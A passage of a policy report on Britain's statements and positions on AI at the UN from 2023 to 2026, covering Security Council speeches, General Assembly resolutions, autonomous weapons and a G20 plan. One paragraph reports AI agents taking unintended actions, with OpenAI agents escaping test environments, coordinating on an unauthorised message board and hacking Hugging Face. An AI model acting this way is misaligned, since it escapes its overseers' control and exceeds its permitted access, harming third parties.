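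China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He said the technology was not "a cake to be divided among a small group of people" and objected to a few countries writing rules for everyone else. Kariuki had tactfully praised the US-led and China-led General Assembly resolutions, and pointed out that both had passed by consensus.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI. He spent much of his speech on the United States, accusing it of writing international rules and then exempting itself, and complaining about its new restrictions on four Russian technology companies. He thought it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. Two speakers earlier, Kariuki had welcomed an American-led declaration on such behaviour. Nebenzia's charge of double standards may have had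 some merit as a criticism of the United States, but it was not an argument against the rules themselves.

### What became of the peacekeeping paper

There is no public sign that Britain finished the paper Kariuki announced, though there is some evidence of the research behind it. Early in 2025 he addressed the UN's committee on peacekeeping, an obvious place to promote the work. In that speech, *Peacekeeping is one of the UN's most valuable tools* (Kariuki, 2025), he said that peacekeepers should have the tools they need, but mentioned neither AI nor the paper.

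At the Arria-formula meeting on AI on 4 April 2025, a British representative said, in almost the same words as Kariuki, that the UK "is authoring a paper" for the department. The United Nations transcript doesn't name the speaker, but the chair thanked him for "his statement", so he was evidently not Woodward.

The best clue is in the British submission on military AI from 2025. There the UK government reported that Ministry of Defence research on AI and peacekeeping "identified ways" in which missions could benefit, with the verb now in the past tense. The research covered three areas:

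- Analysis, including planning for different scenarios and software that gauges the mood of local people from what they say and write.
- Drones and other autonomous systems, to watch large areas or places too dangerous for a permanent presence.
- Logistics, so that medical care and aid reach local people faster and missions earn their trust.

This is probably the same project, or the work the paper was to draw on. Two of the three areas came up again in September 2025, when Lammy told the Council that AI promised peacekeepers highly accurate logistics, "real-time sentiment analysis" and early warning. Ministers therefore seem to have used the findings in their speeches, though it is unclear what happened to the paper.

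It is less clear that the British work reached the UN's peacekeepers. In *Secretary-General’s Review on the Future of All Forms of United Nations Peace*, its submission to a UN review of peace operations, the UK government asked for wider use of AI, drones and satellite imagery but did not refer to any paper of its own. The United Nations (2025) report on peacekeeping that October describes a new AI literacy programme for missions, but its passages on technology don't mention the British work either. The UN's peacekeeping department may have received the paper privately.

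At the April meeting, Russia's representative argued that AI could not solve the real problem facing peace operations, which was their relationship with host countries. Britain's submission to the review partly supports this, since better software is of little use to a mission that can't fly its drones. Officials wrote that without the host government's consent, missions face limits on their movement and may not be allowed to use equipment such as drones.

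### Comparing the three texts

The first three rows of the table list dangers that the British concept note or Woodward mentioned in July 2023. None of them came up in Britain's 2024 statements.

| Subject | Woodward, 20 June | Woodward, 21 October | Kariuki, 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI endangering humanity | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No |
| AI in control of nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
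| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | No | No |
| Disinformation | Yes, but not linked to AI | Yes, as a present use of AI | No |
| AI and biology | No | Yes, as part of a compounding risk | No |
| Early warning | No | Yes, through data analytics | Yes |
| Peacekeeping | No | No | Yes |

Woodward treated disinformation as the AI harm that was already happening. Surprisingly, Kariuki did not mention it eight weeks later in a speech devoted to AI.

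The subjects of the meetings explain much of how Woodward discussed AI. It was natural to describe AI as a target for hackers in a debate on cyber security, and to treat it as one technology among several at a meeting on science. Human extinction would have been out of place in the cyber security speech, which gave AI four sentences between ransomware and spyware.

This explanation doesn't work for the December meeting, which was entirely about AI. According to Security Council Report, the American concept note included a question specifically about safeguards for military uses. Nine of the other fourteen members mentioned autonomous weapons, if only to say that experts in Geneva should deal with them. Blinken and Fu Cong both reported that their presidents had agreed in November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. Slovenia called AI an existential threat as well as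 an opportunity, and South Korea warned that it might escape human control. Kariuki raised none of these matters, although he had ample opportunity.

The other obvious explanation, a change of government, doesn't fit the timing. Woodward spoke in June under Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, two weeks before the general election of 4 July, and Labour was in power for the two later speeches. Her June speech already lacked the warnings the Conservatives had given in 2023, and the two Labour-era speeches differ more than one would expect if they reflected a common new policy.

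Kariuki's last sentence is stronger evidence against a break. He said "we must seize the opportunities and grasp the challenges of AI", including those for peace and security, "decisively and optimistically". Cleverly, a Conservative, had said nearly the same thing towards the end of his July 2023 speech, though he also called for global unity on essential principles. Whoever drafted Kariuki's speech almost certainly had Cleverly's to hand. Government research on military AI also continued. In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe (2024), a research institute, to study its strategic risks and opportunities, and the government published the study that October, three months after the election.

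Labour also saw dangers in AI. In September 2025 Lammy told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon", and he warned of new chemical and biological weapons within easy reach of malign actors and of wars escalating by accident. Nine months earlier, the same government had sent Kariuki to talk about opportunities. The difference may have more to do with who was speaking. Lammy and Cleverly were senior ministers and were freer to give a dramatic speech, whereas a deputy ambassador at another country's event had good reason to keep to agreed, positive material. This is only a guess, because there are so few speeches to go on.

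Like Cleverly in 2023, Woodward, Kariuki and Lammy did not call in their statements for limits on autonomous weapons or for keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. This omission does look like policy. Britain had positions on both issues. In its 2025 submission, the UK government promised to maintain "human political control of its nuclear weapons" at all times. It also noted that governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it welcomed the chance to discuss other military uses of AI. This preference for Geneva explains why Britain made no proposals on autonomous weapons in the Council, but not why it didn't mention them at all, since France and Japan also favoured the Geneva talks and still mentioned the weapons.

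## British positions in wider UN work on AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the UN's written agreements on AI come from the 193-member General Assembly, not the Security Council. Britain has accepted all the main ones, but it has put more effort into working with smaller groups of governments. Its ministers have often used UN meetings to promote agreements they meant to negotiate elsewhere.

### What Britain agreed to in the General Assembly

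| Text | What governments agreed | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024, led by the United States | To promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development, and not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Joined the consensus |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024, led by China | To help developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI | Joined the consensus |
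| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | To set up a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, among other digital commitments | Joined the consensus |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024, led by the Netherlands and South Korea | That international law applies to military AI, and that the Secretary-General should gather governments' views on it | Voted in favour |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | The terms on which the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue would work | Joined the consensus |

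These texts are political commitments, so a government can ignore them without breaking a treaty. Consensus shows only that nobody objected strongly enough to force a vote, so Kariuki's praise in the Council for the first two resolutions is better evidence of British enthusiasm. Britain could support both without much difficulty because the American text was mostly about making AI trustworthy, the Chinese one was mostly about sharing it, and neither covered military uses.

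The military resolution went to a vote and passed by 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. At the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called the resolution a pivotal moment. According to the UN transcript, she said it was the first time the UN had invited governments to consider military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Britain followed up its vote with a 2025 submission on military AI to the Secretary-General.

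The last resolution in the table set up two bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, and it covers only civilian AI. After its 2023 summit, Britain had already commissioned a review similar to the panel's work, the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads that review and now also co-chairs the UN panel.

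All five texts date from Woodward's years as head of mission. But the Assembly's voting records list countries, not diplomats, so they do not show what she did herself.

### Why Britain works through several forums

In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, told the House of Lords that Britain was working with other countries on AI through the AI summits, the G7, the UN, the OECD and partnerships between national AI security institutes. She said the best approach was to keep working with all of them and to be "agile and nimble as the technology develops" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*).

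Britain started the series of international AI summits, and Rishi Sunak hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD has had AI principles since 2019.

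There is a good practical case for working in small groups. They can meet within months and bring in the companies that build the systems, whereas a UN text needs the agreement, or at least the tolerance, of nearly all member states. Different groups can also do different jobs, such as technical institutes testing models, which diplomats in New York can't do.

Most of what these groups produce is voluntary. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty that Britain signed in September 2024. In the Lords debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify it, and argued that voluntary commitments had "clearly failed" to hold governments or developers to account. Lloyd gave no date, but said the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations. The convention excludes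 national defence, so it would not address most of the dangers that the Security Council discusses.

The larger objection is that most countries are left out. In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Seven countries, including Britain, belonged to all of them. When the Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, António Guterres said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

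This objection gained force in February 2025, when Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit. Some 60 countries signed it, including China and India. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That criticism may have been fair, but Britain has signed other vague documents, including the Bletchley Declaration, and the one it refused had inclusion as its theme.

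Including every government doesn't solve the problem either. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) pointed out after the Dialogue that the computing power and the leading companies are concentrated in the United States and China. The other 191 governments can't regulate those companies by agreeing among themselves. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe made a similar point in the Lords, saying that any agreement depended on China and on an American government that would rather lead than regulate. This weakens the case for relying on the UN alone, but also the case for the G7 and the Council of Europe, since China belongs to neither.

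### Autonomous weapons and military AI

In every policy it published up to 2025, Britain opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its main reason is that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, already covers them. Those rules require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon they use, and they prohibit any weapon that can't be used that way.

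The Ministry of Defence added its own policy in 2022. It opposed AI-enabled weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but it did not rule out AI in weapons. The phrase "context-appropriate" matters because a ship's defences, for example, may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. British officials therefore prefer a standard that varies with the situation to a fixed rule that a person must approve every attack.

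Britain has taken an active part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has held for about a decade. In 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Japan and others in proposing draft articles setting out which autonomous weapons existing law forbids. That December it voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked for governments' views but did not call for a treaty. It has also endorsed the voluntary declarations on military AI, including the American one that Kariuki welcomed in the Council. Governments that endorse the American declaration say that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses and that people will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

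Critics think the British position does too little, and UNA-UK wants a treaty. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres called machines that kill without human judgment "morally repugnant" and said that international law must ban them. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, arguing that it is hard to make policy about something without defining it. The government declined to adopt a definition.

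The two sides disagree mainly about whether existing law is clear enough. The law sets out what results a commander must avoid, but not how far the commander must be able to predict what a machine will do, or who is responsible when the machine picks the wrong target. Supporters of a treaty want those questions settled before the weapons spread. Britain argues that governments can clarify the law without adding to it, but their slow progress makes that argument less persuasive. The Geneva group works by consensus, so one country can hold it up.

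The group's mandate ran to the end of 2026, which was also Guterres's deadline for a ban. On 24 November he was still arguing for the ban, telling the Security Council that killer robots "must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. His deadline will almost certainly pass without a treaty.

Chris Elmore's speech at the Council's maritime debate in October 2026 is the closest a British minister has come to addressing autonomous weapons there. According to Newsroom America, he warned that governments and armed groups could obtain uncrewed weapons more and more easily and use them to threaten shipping. He asked for rigorous testing and stronger cyber defences. An uncrewed weapon may have a human operating it remotely, so this was not a statement about autonomy. He also praised the first global framework of rules for autonomous merchant ships, but proposed nothing similar for armed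 ones.

### Disinformation in 2023, superintelligence in 2025

The British statements at the Arria-formula meetings had narrower subjects. In December 2023 Mungo Woodifield said AI made it "easier, quicker and cheaper" to spread false information in hundreds of languages, and expressed concern about the 2024 elections, in which billions of people would vote. His speech, *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, repeated the four principles Cleverly had given the Council in July, but "responsible" now included support for sustainable growth and the lawful, accountable use of data. Woodifield also supported a UN code of conduct for online platforms and cited the Bletchley summit as proof that governments saw the urgency of AI-made deception.

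At the April 2025 meeting, the unnamed British speaker discussed the peacekeeping paper. Afina proposed that the Council hold an annual session to assess AI and its effects on security. This would have suited Britain because it required no new institution or rules.

David Lammy's speech of 24 September 2025 was the most dramatic British statement on AI in the Council. He said that everyone, "diplomat, peacebuilder, terrorist", now carried superhuman expertise in a smartphone, and that superintelligence was on the horizon, "able to operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf".

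Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Lammy's description fits more modest systems, AI agents that carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision. His line is hard to assess as a forecast because he gave no date or evidence, but it proved a good description of agents. Within a year, they were acting on people's behalf often enough to cause the incidents that brought AI back to the Council in 2026.

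Lammy's remedy was thin if he believed that a technology more capable than any human expert was close. He said there was "only one way forward", which was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. He welcomed the Secretary-General's report on military AI, which resulted from the December 2024 resolution, as an opportunity to build "new safeguards and guardrails", but did not say what they should be. He also pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and to the safety report that Bengio, one of the day's briefers, had chaired.

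### From the December 2025 statement to the Global Dialogue

Woodward left New York nine days after that debate. Three months later Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued their joint statement on AI and the Council. It contained little that Britain would have found difficult to accept. According to the Stimson Center, the four countries said that governments must use AI in accordance with international law, urged others to help "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks", and took no position on how the world should govern AI. Lammy had reaffirmed international law in September. Britain gave no public reason for not joining, but its absence is not good evidence of a policy, since ten other Council members did not join either.

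The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI. Two weeks earlier, Baroness Lloyd had told the Lords that Britain would share its best practice in such dialogues so that global standards could follow the British approach. No British speech at the Geneva meeting has been identified.

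On the morning the Dialogue opened, Yvette Cooper, then British Foreign Secretary, published a magazine essay with Chatham House, a London research institute. Cooper (2026), *Britain’s place in the new world order*, covered foreign policy in general but attracted attention for its passage on AI. Bernama's *Uk's Cooper* reported her argument that governments had reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after seeing their "terrifying power", and that they must not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima".

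This is a good argument for starting early. The nuclear example is less encouraging about the chances of success, because the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was not signed until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Cooper was addressing British readers and the press, so these words are not Britain's statement to the Dialogue.

Many of the participants in Geneva had other priorities. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Guterres said private investors had put nearly half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure the year before, and called public spending on AI in developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. Britain's £58 million programme in Africa offers the kind of help these countries want, but it is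 very small compared with that private investment.

### The Council meeting of September 2026

Loss of control of AI went from a hypothetical risk to a real one over the summer of 2026. *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament by the British minister for AI (Narayan, 2026), described several cases in which agents had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. In the most serious, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

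France held the Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) identifies it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Woodward had argued for the 2023 meeting on the grounds that humans direct AI, which does not cover cases where they lose control of it.

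Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep those systems safe. Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

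Ed Miliband, who had succeeded Cooper as Foreign Secretary, spoke for Britain. The fullest account of his remarks is a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang Xuqian and Tan Jingjing, 2026). According to it, he said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. He also said that people could really obtain AI's enormous benefits only with regulation in place. This is a paraphrase in translation, so the wording may not be his. Even so, Miliband's view that the benefits depend on regulation clearly differs in emphasis from Kariuki's speech, which had presented them as something to seize.

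The other permanent members' statements showed how hard that would be to arrange internationally. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each country to decide on its own controls. France, which was chairing, asked for common rules drawn up within the UN. As Shang and Tan report his remarks, Miliband was closer to the French position than to the American one, but he did not ask for the UN to write the rules.

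### Burnham's turn to the G20

The British government had already chosen to pursue global AI standards through the G20. In his first speech to the General Assembly, on the evening before the Council met, Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, said AI would be at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted governments everywhere to work from the same principles and standards. Donald Trump, who addressed the Assembly earlier that day, had said that his country rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. He evidently hoped to work closely with Washington on security while persuading it to accept global standards despite Trump's refusal.

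In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) revived the British concern with disinformation, which Kariuki had left out in 2024. Burnham accused Russia of spending around £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information, said that AI would "multiply the threat", and ordered work to begin on a National Centre for Information Defence.

Burnham gave more detail on the G20 plan on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact":

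- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third are close to what Bengio and Amodei had asked of the Council. An inspector could check both, unlike the four principles Cleverly offered in 2023. The first is much harder, because no one yet has a reliable way to ensure that an advanced system does what people want.

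The G20 suits Britain's purposes better than the G7 because it includes China, India, Brazil and the African Union as well as the United States. However, most UN members still have no seat of their own there, and G20 members are not obliged to agree. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concluded that Britain would need the support of both the United States and China. Those two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests that incident reporting is the part of the British plan with the best chance of success.
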